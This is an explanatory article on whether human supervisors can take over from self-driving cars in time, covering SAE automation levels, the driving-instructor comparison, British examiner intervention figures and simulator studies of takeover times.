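# Can people take over from a self-driving car in time? Human supervision and the driving-instructor comparison

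## Who watches a self-driving car, and what taking over involves

People call a car self-driving if its software steers, brakes and accelerates during part or all of a trip. Some of these cars carry riders through cities with no driver, and some of those have no steering wheel. Others, including cars with the systems that Mercedes-Benz and BMW now sell to private buyers, need a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the software makes a mistake. The case for allowing these supervised cars on public roads depends largely on that person. People often compare the arrangement to a driving lesson, in which an instructor sits ready with a second brake pedal. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the person can see, reach and do in the few seconds before a crash.

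### What each level demands of the person

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a typical human driver could manage). Questions about human supervision arise at Levels 2, 3 and 4. These levels differ in how the work is divided between person and machine, not in how well the car drives.

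At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the person watches the road, recognises hazards and responds to whatever the system misses. A Level 2 system cannot recognise some hazards at all. The person therefore remains the driver at every moment, even with both hands in their lap. "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving," according to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard.

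At Level 3 the system does all the driving, including watching the road, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours the manufacturer designed it for. The person may look away but must still be able to drive when the car issues a takeover request, a signal that they must now take control. SAE International's standard calls this a "request to intervene". The car then keeps driving for at least several seconds, though the standard gives no exact figure. The standard calls the required state of mind "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring with the example of someone who hears a telephone ring without having been monitoring the telephone. Receptivity also covers signs other than the car's alerts, so if a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, a Level 3 user must respond even without an alert.

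A Level 4 system also handles its own failures. If it cannot continue and nobody takes over, it brings the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. Depending on the fault, the car may stop in its lane or on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. Some Level 3 cars can do this in easy circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder, but a Level 4 car must do it whenever necessary, short of a catastrophe such as a complete loss of power. Nobody aboard has to watch or respond, so even a person asleep in the driver's seat counts as a passenger.

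A car's automation level records what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A Level 4 prototype with an employee at the wheel is still Level 4, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for responding to a takeover request. The level specifies who has which duty, but not whether people can perform it, which has to be tested. SAE International also advises against the word "self-driving", because people use it for anything from a car with no driver to one that only helps with steering.

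### The people who watch

Who is watching a car does not depend only on its level of automation. Companies also have employees supervise systems that are intended to run without a driver, either from inside the car or remotely on screens.

| Role | Controls in reach | Must they watch? | Do they get a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver (Level 2) | Steering wheel and pedals | Yes, the whole time | Sometimes; the system may miss the hazard altogether |
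| Fallback-ready user (Level 3) | Steering wheel and pedals | No, but they must be able to respond | Yes, a takeover request, provided the car detects the problem |
| Safety driver (test vehicle) | Steering wheel and pedals | Yes, the whole time | They cannot count on one |
| Passenger-seat monitor (robotaxi) | No steering wheel or ordinary pedals; at most a way to stop the car | Yes | They cannot count on one |
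| Remote operator | Camera views, plus either a channel for instructions or remote steering and braking | Only while helping or driving | The car's call for help usually starts the work |
| Plain passenger | None for driving; perhaps a stop control | No | They need none |

Supervising drivers are easy to find in late 2026. Langness (2026), in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, took Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro into San Francisco traffic. The driver enters a destination and the system attempts the whole trip. According to a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), the system changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, but the driver must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road and remains responsible. BMW lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Its iX3 stops at a red light and can set off again at green,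 but not if a cabin camera detects that the driver is inattentive (BMWBLOG, *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech*, 2026). That camera is an example of driver monitoring, in which sensors judge from gaze, head position or hands on the wheel whether the driver is paying attention. BMW is still extending its assistance. Boeriu (2026), in *BMW's December Update Teaches Its Driver Assistant To Stop At Red Lights*, describes an update that adds red-light stops for cars in the United States.

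The two German firms, by contrast, have almost stopped selling cars that rely on a fallback-ready user. Mercedes won German approval for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in late 2021 and brought it to the United States in 2023. There it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The German version later reached 95 km/h, the most the old computers could handle. Mercedes left the system out of the S-Class facelift of January 2026. At the time its chief executive expected a return within two to three years, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*. By November, 凤凰网 was reporting that the company's technology chief planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4.

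BMW's version ran at up to 60 km/h, did not work in rain or below 3°C, and cost €5,110 in Germany. Too few people bought it for BMW to make money. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, confirms that the facelifted 7 Series does not have it. Drivers presumably still have this role in cars that both firms have already sold, but neither firm's current flagship offers it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions*, which gives guidance for engineers, that most studies of takeovers concern Level 3. The two makers have thus moved their customers from the role that researchers have studied most to one where drivers may get no warning.

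A safety driver is trained and paid to supervise the car, and has the same wheel and pedals as any motorist. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this person as the last layer of defence against the car's errors, including errors in its built-in safety layers, so waiting for an alert would defeat the purpose. Mercedes and the Chinese firm Momenta are probably using safety drivers in Abu Dhabi, where they are testing Level 4 S-Class prototypes on public roads, but 凤凰网 does not mention who, if anyone, sits behind the wheel.

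Passenger-seat monitors became familiar through Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, but Tesla has been removing them from the cars. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, reported that some monitors moved in January 2026 into cars that followed the taxis. In September, Tesla claimed more than a million miles without monitors on board (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The company's total does not establish that every taxi now runs without a monitor.

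The term "remote operator" covers two jobs that SAE International distinguishes. A remote assistant advises the car when it encounters a situation it cannot handle. For example, if the car stops for an object in its lane, the assistant can look through its cameras, recognise an empty bag and tell the car to proceed, but the car still does all the driving. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time and can overrule the system. This distinction affects the system's level of automation, because a system that relies even occasionally on a remote person to take over when it fails is Level 3, regardless of how its maker labels it.

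*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, makes this kind of argument against Tesla. It cites five interventions by remote operators, found in crash reports from the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, as grounds for doubting that the robotaxis are Level 4. The count alone cannot settle this, because a car that parks itself after a fault is still Level 4 if a remote driver then takes it back to the depot. One would need to know whether the operators stepped in before or after the cars had reached a safe stop. The reports do at least suggest that Tesla's service uses remote operators.

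The plain passenger has no part in the driving. Tesla's Cybercab, for example, has no steering wheel (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*). *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) reports that it was carrying riders without a driver in December. A steering wheel would not by itself give the passenger a part in the driving. The Model Y cars in Tesla's fleet have one, but their software reportedly does not respond when a passenger turns it (BGR, *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*).

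### The steps of a takeover

In a takeover, a person takes control from the car. It can start with a takeover request or with the person's own decision to intervene. Either way, the person has to complete several steps, and a delay at any step leaves less road in which to respond.

1. **See the problem.** The person has to be looking in the right direction, or else hear or feel an alert. Steady watching without driving is tiring, as SWOV's *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute, observes.
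2. **Understand it.** This includes knowing what the car is currently doing. SWOV gives the case of a driver who wrongly believes that the distance-keeping system is on and so brakes too late.
3. **Decide to act.** The person must conclude that the car will not deal with the hazard by itself. Someone who trusts the system more than it deserves will wait longer.
4. **Move a hand or foot** to the wheel or the pedals.
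5. **Wait for the car to respond.** Brakes take a moment to build up force, and a turn of the wheel takes a moment to change the car's path.
6. **Regain stable control,** without leaving the lane or hitting the car alongside. Long reliance on automation may erode this skill.

A takeover request helps mainly with the first and third steps, because it draws the person's attention and signals that the car will not handle the situation. It does not identify the hazard for someone who has just looked up from a film. In a silent failure, where the car makes an error that it does not detect or announce, the person has to do every step without help.

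Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the start of the critical event if there is no request, to the first deliberate steering or pedal input, which is step four. A short takeover time does not guarantee a good takeover, because the driver may still brake too gently or swerve into the next lane.

The time available to take over depends on the situation on the road. Time to collision is the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres every second, so a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead is 150 ÷ 30 = 5 seconds away. If that vehicle were moving in the same direction at 72 km/h, the gap would close at 10 metres per second, and the time to collision would be 15 seconds.

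The driver has less than those 5 seconds, because the time budget runs from the takeover request, or the first visible sign of trouble, to the moment when a crash can no longer be avoided, which comes before the impact. If the driver can only avoid a crash by braking, and the car slows by 8 metres per second every second (hard braking on a dry road), it needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. Braking therefore has to begin within about 3.1 seconds of the car being 150 metres away. Ignoring the brakes' own delay, a driver who brakes after 2 seconds stops about 34 metres short of the stopped vehicle, while one who brakes after 4 seconds hits it at about 74 km/h.

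Researchers measure the time budget to different end points. Bloomfield and colleagues count up to the impending crash, which would give the full 5 seconds here. That is still well short of the 8 to 10 seconds that, on their reading of the literature, let a driver take over comfortably.

### Having an override and being safer for it

An override exists if the person's input changes what the car does. Level 2 and Level 3 systems have to disengage at once when the person in the driver's seat wants control, so that person has an override. They may still be unable to use it in time, because the takeover time plus the car's response has to fit inside the time budget. In the example above, one driver prevents the crash and another doesn't, although both have the same working brake pedal.

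A timely intervention does not necessarily make the trip safer. People sometimes intervene when the car was not about to make a mistake, and a needless emergency stop on a motorway can cause a collision. For this reason, SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay handing over control. In one of its examples, a passenger asks to drive while the car is in a high-speed convoy, where the gaps between vehicles may be too small for a human driver to keep safely. The system may move the car out of the convoy before handing over control.

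## The driving-instructor comparison and what it assumes

Learners drive on public roads before they can drive safely, and most societies accept the danger because an experienced adult sits beside them. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (Templeton, 2018) applies the same reasoning to unfinished automated cars. Brad Templeton, a consultant who writes about automated driving, published the essay after an Uber test car with an employee at the wheel killed a pedestrian. Critics were asking whether companies had turned the public into test subjects.

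Templeton compares testing an automated car to teaching a teenager to drive. A beginner learns the basics in a car park or on a private road, but soon has to practise in traffic with an adult, often an instructor who has a second brake pedal. Templeton remembers swerving away from a car that passed very close during one of his own lessons, and his instructor braking for him. Developers of automated cars also begin on closed tracks and then need to test in traffic, where a safety driver does the instructor's job. Templeton thinks a society that lets unskilled and often reckless teenagers practise this way has little reason to stop machines from doing the same.

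Templeton grants that such tests put the public at risk and proposes a limit: the car and its safety driver together should crash no more often than an ordinary person in an ordinary car. By his figures, that means about one injury crash in every 2 million miles and one death in every 80 million. A company that kept within the limit would endanger people about as much as pizza delivery does, for a much larger possible benefit. Without some such limit, the comparison would justify testing any car, however bad, as long as someone sat in the driver's seat.

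He also points out where the two cases differ. One difference favours the machine, because a teenager's lesson improves one driver, whereas a developer can copy each improvement to every car in the fleet. The other differences count against it. Developers have billions to spend, so they can afford safer alternatives that no family could. People also begin with better perception and judgement than software, and they learn faster. Safety driving, he writes, is "a bit harder than driving instructing, because it takes so long", and it gets harder still as the car improves and the supervisor has less to do.

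### Six premises

Spelled out, the argument depends on six claims about the person and the car.

1. *Control.* The supervisor can override the car at once.
2. *Visibility.* The car's errors show early enough for someone to correct them.
3. *Attention.* The supervisor is watching when an error happens.
4. *Competence.* The supervisor's correction leaves everyone safer than they would have been without it.
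5. *Independence.* The supervisor's lapses do not become more common as the car gets better.
6. *Purpose.* The risk is brief, and it buys learning.

The argument is more fragile than it looks because it requires control, visibility, attention and competence all at the same moment. If each is present for 99 out of 100 dangerous errors, and they fail independently, the supervisor corrects 0.99⁴ of the errors, or about 96 in 100, and misses about four. A developer who showed that safety drivers nearly always have working brakes, or nearly always watch the road, would have established only one of the four conditions.

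The independence assumption concerns how the miss rate changes over months of supervision. Templeton treats the errors of car and driver as roughly independent, and hopes that people watch more closely in complicated traffic, where the software is most likely to fail. But he doubts this assumption will hold as the software improves, because he suspects the car may become good enough to make its supervisor inattentive before it is good enough to drive unsupervised.

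### Does the risk buy learning?

Unlike the other premises, the premise about purpose cannot be settled by measuring reaction times or attention. It depends on what benefit the public gets in return for the risk, and on whether something safer would provide the same benefit.

The case is fairly good for a test fleet. A new driver's practice benefits mainly that driver and the people they will later meet on the road, but a developer who finds out why a test car failed to slow for a cyclist can correct the fault in thousands of cars that have never encountered one. An intervention improves the fleet only if someone records it, traces its cause and changes the software without breaking something that worked before. Templeton doesn't mention that copying software also spreads a new fault as widely as an improvement, whereas teaching a teenager badly affects only that teenager's driving.

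Two readers who commented under the essay suggested alternatives to testing on public roads. Michael DeKort argued that public-road training and testing would take impossible amounts of time and money and would cause thousands of crashes once companies moved on to dangerous scenarios. He wanted at least 99.99% of the work done in simulation. A commenter named Dan made a more modest proposal for testing failures of recognition. A person would drive a car with the full set of sensors towards a fire engine parked on a private track, and testers would then feed the recordings to the software to see whether it identifies the obstacle. They could vary the speed, the light and the bend of the road without letting the software control the brakes.

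Templeton had discussed a version of this. In what he calls shadow driving, a person drives and engineers later compare the software's decisions with the person's. The method works only for one instant at a time, because once the software would have steered differently, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Simulation can show that, but in 2018 he thought simulated cameras were often too unrealistic and accurate simulation of radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) was close to impossible. Simulators have presumably improved since. His other reason for supervised driving on real roads holds up better. He argued that people will not trust a car without a record on real roads, however well it performs on a track or in simulation, and that somebody has to supervise the car while it builds that record.

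So testing on public roads can meet the purpose premise if the developer has first learned what it can from cheaper and safer methods. For example, no company needs to test in traffic to learn the lesson of Dan's fire engine.

The premise also requires the risk to be brief, and whether it is depends largely on who is supervising. A learner needs a supervising adult only until they pass a driving test. A company running a test programme also hopes to remove the safety driver eventually, though this may take many years or never happen. The buyer of a Level 2 car has to supervise it for as long as they own it, unless the maker someday redesigns and recertifies it. Those trips may give the maker useful data. If they don't, the only benefits of taking the risk are comfort and perhaps some safety on the journey itself.

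That arrangement can still be reasonable. Templeton observes that people accept cruise control, which also turns the driver into a supervisor of the pedals. Cruise control is acceptable as a product because it is useful and safe enough today, and a supervised car sold to the public has to meet the same standard. Society makes allowances for learners because they will soon stop needing help, but a carmaker cannot use that excuse for a supervised car.

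### What a second brake can do

The comparison gets much of its appeal from the instructor's pedal. Dual controls are a second brake pedal and, in manual cars, a second clutch pedal on the instructor's side. Cables or rods typically connect them to the learner's pedals, so when the instructor presses the brake, the car slows as if the learner had braked. The second clutch disconnects the engine from the wheels, which lets the instructor stop without stalling. If the learner panics and keeps a foot on the accelerator, the engine races but doesn't drive the car.

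The instructor can't lift the learner's foot off the accelerator in either a manual or an automatic car. An automatic also has no clutch pedal to disconnect the engine, so the instructor has to brake against the engine for as long as the learner presses the accelerator. If the car is in good condition, its brakes can still stop it, but over a longer distance.

The instructor's brake pedal can't steer the car either. If a learner swings towards a cyclist, braking slows the car but doesn't turn it away, so the instructor has to reach across and pull the wheel, against the learner's grip if necessary. If a learner hesitates halfway across a junction, the safest course may be to drive on, which an instructor with only a brake and a clutch can't do. Some cars have a duplicate accelerator, but Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) requires it to be removed or disconnected before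 a driving test, according to its guidance for examiners, *Car driving test*. The instructor also can't release the brake if the learner stamps on it with a lorry close behind.

A supervising driver or safety driver has more control over the car than a driving instructor does, because they sit at the full set of controls, though a monitor in the passenger seat has less than the instructor.

A car braking hard takes 56 metres to stop from 108 km/h but only about 11 metres from 30 mph (48 km/h). Much of a beginner's practice takes place at town speeds, where an instructor who brakes slightly late may still prevent a collision. This advantage can disappear at very low speeds, because obstacles are much closer. A car reversing at 5 km/h reaches a bumper half a metre away in 0.36 seconds, which is hardly enough time for anyone to notice the mistake and press a pedal.

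### How often examiners step in

Instructors do not report every lesson to the state, but examiners record every driving test. An examiner sits where an instructor would, beside a driver who may make a dangerous mistake at any moment. However, an instructor would probably intervene sooner, because an examiner wants to see what the candidate does unaided and may intervene only for public safety. The candidate should also be nearly ready to drive alone, unlike an instructor's usual pupil.

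DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking* distinguishes verbal from physical interventions. A verbal intervention is an urgent instruction that stops a situation from becoming dangerous. Advice given when there is no immediate danger does not count. In a physical intervention, the examiner uses the dual controls or takes hold of the steering wheel. Examiners separately grade a candidate's mistake as "serious" if it is potentially dangerous or breaks the law, and as "dangerous" if it puts someone or something in actual danger, even if the examiner's intervention prevented any harm. The guide's example of a dangerous fault is a candidate who misjudges an approaching vehicle so badly when pulling out of a junction that the examiner has to act to avoid a collision.

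In 2022 examiners intervened physically in about 1 test in 8, according to *Driving test statistics* (2022), a notice from MSA GB, an association of driving instructors. DVSA (2023) counted 1.67 million car tests that year, so roughly 209,000 would have involved a physical intervention, or about one intervention for every five hours of testing. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) gives a higher total of 1.83 million tests for 2024-25. At the same rate, examiners would have intervened in about 229,000 of them.

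DVSA uses four warning signs to decide which instructors to inspect first, and one is physical intervention in 10% or more of the tests taken by an instructor's pupils (Great-Rex, 2021, *ADI standards checks*). The 2022 national rate of 1 in 8, or 12.5%, was above that threshold, although it also includes candidates who came to the test without an instructor.

The nearest thing to a figure for how often examiners fail comes from older records of the Driving Standards Agency (DSA), which ran the test before DVSA. DSA's *Risk assessment of the car driving test* (2013) gives 477 reported incidents on car tests in 2009-10, most of them collisions. Of these, 115 were serious enough to need medical treatment, and 197 happened in car parks, perhaps partly because examiners have very little time to intervene there. Examiners conducted 1,534,016 car tests that year, according to DSA's reply to a freedom-of-information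 request, so there was about one reported incident for every 3,200 tests.

But a miss rate is the number of failures divided by the number of dangerous errors, and most tests contain no dangerous error. One way to estimate the number of errors is to apply the 2022 intervention rate to the 2009-10 tests. That gives about 192,000 tests with an intervention, so 477 incidents would mean about one miss for every 400 dangerous errors.

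A second estimate uses data on dangerous faults from closer in time. DSA recorded 151,087 dangerous faults on car tests in 2010-11, or 0.094 per test. At that rate, there would have been about 144,000 in 2009-10, which gives a miss rate of about 1 in 300. Applying the rate to the previous year seems safe enough, since failed tests averaged 0.18 dangerous faults in both years.

The number of misses is just as uncertain. Across all types of vehicle, DSA counted 58 tests in 2009 that ended early because of an accident and on which the examiner had marked a dangerous fault. Using 58 instead of 477 excludes many crashes that the candidate did not cause, along with minor bumps after which the test continued. But the agency's records of damaged vehicles suggest that 477 may be too low. Reports of no damage or minor damage rose from 385 in 2009 to 1,143 in 2010, while reports of major damage rose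 only from 71 to 78. A real rise in crashes would probably have increased major damage too, so staff had most likely begun to report small knocks that they used to ignore. If the figure for car tests missed as many incidents as the whole rise implies, the true number would have been nearer 1,300.

| Incidents taken as misses | Dangerous errors | Rough miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 477 reported incidents, 2009-10 | About 192,000, from the 2022 intervention rate | 1 in 400 |
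| 477 reported incidents, 2009-10 | About 144,000, from the 2010-11 rate of dangerous faults | 1 in 300 |
| 58 tests ended by an accident, with a dangerous fault, 2009 | About 144,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| About 1,300, allowing for unreported knocks | About 144,000 | 1 in 110 |

These estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and the true value could fall outside their range. The top row combines interventions from 2022 with crashes from more than a decade earlier, when candidates may have been better or worse prepared. The 477 incidents include an unknown number that other people caused, for example by running into the back of a test car at a red light. They may also include some of the 166 verbal assaults on staff that the agency mentions alongside them. Counting either kind of incident would make examiners look worse than they are.

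Other distortions make examiners look more reliable than they are. Many interventions prevented no crash, because the candidate would have braked a moment later or the other driver would have made room. And when an examiner reacts too late but the other car swerves clear, nobody records the failure. The table therefore shows how often a dangerous error ended in a reported incident. The share of errors that examiners failed to correct in time must be larger, but we can't tell from these records how much larger.

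Even so, dangerous mistakes on British driving tests seldom lead to a crash, and the conditions of the test help to explain why. The test takes only 38 to 40 minutes, at least 30 of them spent driving. The examiner has a clear view all round, their own mirror and a duty to mark every fault, so their attention is unlikely to drift far. They can also end the test. In 2009, the DSA recorded 6,667 tests of all kinds that examiners had failed in the interests of public safety.

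Examiners can also see many mistakes coming. In failed car tests in 2009-10, DSA counted 27,618 dangerous faults of observation at junctions and 12,835 in the use of mirrors before a change of direction. Together they make up about a third of the dangerous faults on those tests. An examiner can see that a candidate has not turned their head and can prepare to brake before the car moves into danger. A supervisor has no similar sign of whether the software has noticed an approaching van, unless the maker provides a display of what the car has detected. Another 8,615 dangerous faults concerned steering, which a brake pedal does little to correct.

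The examiner figures thus show what a person in the passenger seat can do when attention and visibility are both about as good as they get. They are not evidence that someone in the third hour of watching a car that has made no mistakes would do as well.

### Learners with no second brake

Much of learning to drive takes place without dual controls. DVSA's *Helping parents understand the learning to drive process* (2022) reports research in which 76% of learners who had passed their test said they had practised privately as well as taking lessons. The supervisor on these trips is often a parent in an ordinary family car. Young Car Driver's *Supervise a learner driver* explains that this person is legally in charge of the car. In an emergency, though, they can do little except shout, pull the wheel or reach for the parking brake if the car has one between the seats. British rules make some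 allowance for this by letting learners drive on a motorway only with an approved instructor and dual controls.

Learners driving with their parents crash far less often than new drivers on their own, even though the parents have no second brake. This suggests that a second brake is not the main thing that keeps learners safe. In *Changes in Collision Rates Among Novice Drivers During the First Months of Driving*, Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) studied the records of new drivers in Nova Scotia, Canada. Few learners had collisions while supervised. The collision rate jumped once they were licensed to drive alone, then fell by about two-fifths over the next six months.

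Gershon, Ehsani, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Crash Risk and Risky Driving Behavior Among Adolescents During Learner and Independent Driving Periods*, put cameras and motion sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia and recorded them from the learner stage into independent driving. In their first three months of independent driving, the teenagers' rate of crashes and near-crashes was about eight times as high as in their last three months as learners. Their skill cannot have dropped suddenly when they got their licences, since if anything they had more practice by then.

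The eightfold rise overstates how much the supervisor's reactions protect a learner, because other things also change when the teenager gets a license. A newly licensed teenager may drive at night, in the rain or with friends, on trips that a parent would have refused or postponed. Sharp braking, hard cornering and fast acceleration also became much more common in the Virginia cars once the parent was gone. Some of the protection must therefore have come from the learner driving more carefully with a parent in the car, which doesn't require the parent to react quickly.

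Talking also helps keep supervised practice safe. A parent who says "there's a bike coming up on your left" warns the learner several seconds before anyone would need to brake, so the learner has time to respond. The parent also picks the roads, starting with quiet streets and leaving busy roundabouts until later. Learners are usually frightened of crashing, so they drive slowly, leave large gaps and wait for an easy opening in the traffic, which gives the parent more time to react. Neither study separates these effects from emergency takeovers, so it is unclear how much each contributes. But since most parents have no brake pedal of their own, this kind of prevention probably accounts for most of the safety in family practice.

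The driving test removes much of that prevention. The examiner follows a route that has to include difficult junctions, and keeps quiet to see what the candidate will do. Without these gentler means of supervision, emergency takeover matters a great deal. Examiners have to intervene physically in 1 test in 8, even though the candidates are supposedly ready to drive alone.

A supervised car resembles a driving test more than a drive with a parent. The supervisor can refuse to switch the system on in heavy rain, and the maker can limit it to certain roads and speeds, much as a parent chooses a quiet street. But unlike a learner, the car does not slow down when its supervisor gasps or leave a larger gap because it is nervous. If it fails to detect a cyclist, the supervisor usually cannot correct it by pointing the cyclist out, and has to brake or steer instead. The low crash rate of learners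 driving with their parents is weak evidence that supervisors will do this in time.

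## How quickly people take over when the car warns them

A driving instructor gets no alarm before a learner makes a mistake, so has to keep watching. A Level 3 user may look away, because the car is supposed to issue a takeover request when it detects a problem. The premise that the person is paying attention matters much less here, but the time budget matters more, because someone who wasn't watching has to find out what is wrong and deal with it before the time runs out.

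### The standard experiment

Most researchers study takeovers in driving simulators. A volunteer practises switching the automation on and off, then lets the car drive down a virtual motorway while doing an absorbing task. An alarm sounds, often with a hazard ahead, and the simulator records when the volunteer first deliberately steers or brakes. A common threshold for a deliberate action is turning the wheel 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of its travel, which excludes resting a hand on the wheel.

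Gold, Damböck and colleagues ran an early takeover experiment, published in 2013 as *Take over!*, that many others copied. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at up to 120 km/h, and told them that the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it asked for help. The volunteers searched for targets on a screen, with a running score to keep them interested. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up on the instrument panel, just as the vehicle in front swerved away, revealing a crash in the right-hand lane. Half the volunteers were then 5 seconds from the wreck, and the other half 7 seconds. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which the researchers had left empty.

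The researchers excluded four people who had noticed the crash in some other way. Of the other 28, those with 5 seconds of warning first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. Those with 7 seconds took 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. People with two extra seconds of warning therefore used more than one of them before acting, which left less than one extra second for the manoeuvre.

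The shorter warning also led to some poor decisions. Three people in the 5-second group made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most people who changed lanes didn't look over their shoulder first, which did no harm because the middle lane was empty.

A separate group drove the same road by hand, without an alarm, and braked or swerved much less sharply. When the wreck appeared 5 seconds ahead, their peak acceleration averaged 2.89 m/s², against 6.81 m/s² for people taking over from automation. With 7 seconds, the figures were 1.78 and 5.67 m/s². The extra two seconds did not make up for having been away from the driving, since people taking over with 7 seconds still reacted more sharply than manual drivers with 5. The difference between the two automated groups could easily be chance in a sample this small, so the experiment is better evidence that automation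 worsens the response than that 7 seconds is much safer than 5.

### When nothing is urgent

Many takeovers involve no wreck; a car might prompt its user to drive because their motorway exit is coming up. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied these calmer handovers with 26 drivers, who either monitored the system or read a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's summary, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated motorway driving was at 70 mph (113 km/h), and requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

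The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The newspaper readers were slower on average, and their times varied more.

Nobody in this experiment had a reason to hurry, so a takeover time of 25 seconds doesn't mean that the driver needed 25 seconds to avoid a crash. With time to spare, it is sensible to fold the newspaper, move the seat forward and check the mirrors before taking the wheel. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) explain this with a distinction from older research on braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to respond. A long takeover time may reflect either. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues put the median extra time that people take without time pressure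 at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what else they are doing.

Gold and colleagues measured something close to what people can do in an emergency, while Eriksson and Stanton measured what people do when left to themselves, which is the better guide for a planned handover. Eriksson warns that a lead time of about 7 seconds, taken from emergency experiments, could make an ordinary handover stressful and lead drivers to swerve or brake harshly for no reason. Harsh braking may be worth the risk to avoid a wreck, but not when the car is just approaching a motorway exit.

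### What 129 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 experiments from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down for a minute, so drivers had no need to hurry.

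Within individual experiments, the researchers also compared conditions that differed in one respect. These comparisons are stronger evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between laboratories, although some use only four or five experiments.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time | Five or fewer experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower | No |
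| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower | No |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task | 1.19 s slower | Yes |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | 0.49 s slower | Yes |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower | No |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | No |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster | No |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster | Yes |
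| Request that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 s faster | Yes |

Holding a phone or tablet delays a takeover much more than looking at a fixed screen does, partly because moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing and understanding the alarm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Level 3 users should not hold devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted display is safer. A sound or vibration works better than an icon because people can notice it while looking elsewhere. More elaborate alarms achieve little. For example, alarms that indicate the direction of the hazard did not make people respond faster, though they might help people choose the right response.

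Practice makes the overall average takeover time look shorter than it should. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, and people were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. An owner whose car has worked without trouble for months may face an urgent request with no recent practice. Such owners probably take longer than 2.72 seconds on average, though these experiments can't show how much longer.

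People take over faster when the situation is more urgent. When a crash was less than about 8 seconds away, or the researchers had told people to react as fast as possible, takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds across groups. In the least urgent situations, they averaged 3.95 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to separate the effects of different factors. For an urgent situation with an audible alarm, a visual task and no handheld device, it gives 2.15 seconds at Level 3 and 1.62 seconds at Level 2, which suggests that people take over about half a second sooner when they are responsible for watching the road. They found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reflexes by responding early out of caution.

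Only five of the experiments used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower, but they also know researchers are watching and probably expect something to happen. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and report that times from real cars can differ substantially from simulator times. In one set of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. Many of those drivers were presumably employees testing the cars, whose job was to be ready to take over. The simulator results are therefore better evidence of which conditions slow people down than of exactly how long people take.

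### The slow drivers behind the average

If a car gave drivers exactly the mean takeover time, many would not have enough time to take over. Takeover times are also skewed, because no one can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but a few people take several times as long as the rest, and these slow responses cause the crashes.

Zhang and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but this describes differences between group averages, not between individual drivers, so it doesn't show how common slow takeovers are. Suppose two groups of drivers both average 2.72 seconds, and the times in each follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow times. If the standard deviation among drivers is 0.5 seconds in the first group and 1.5 seconds in the second, fewer than 1 driver in 1,000 would take longer than 5.1 seconds in the first, compared with about 70 in 1,000 in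 the second.

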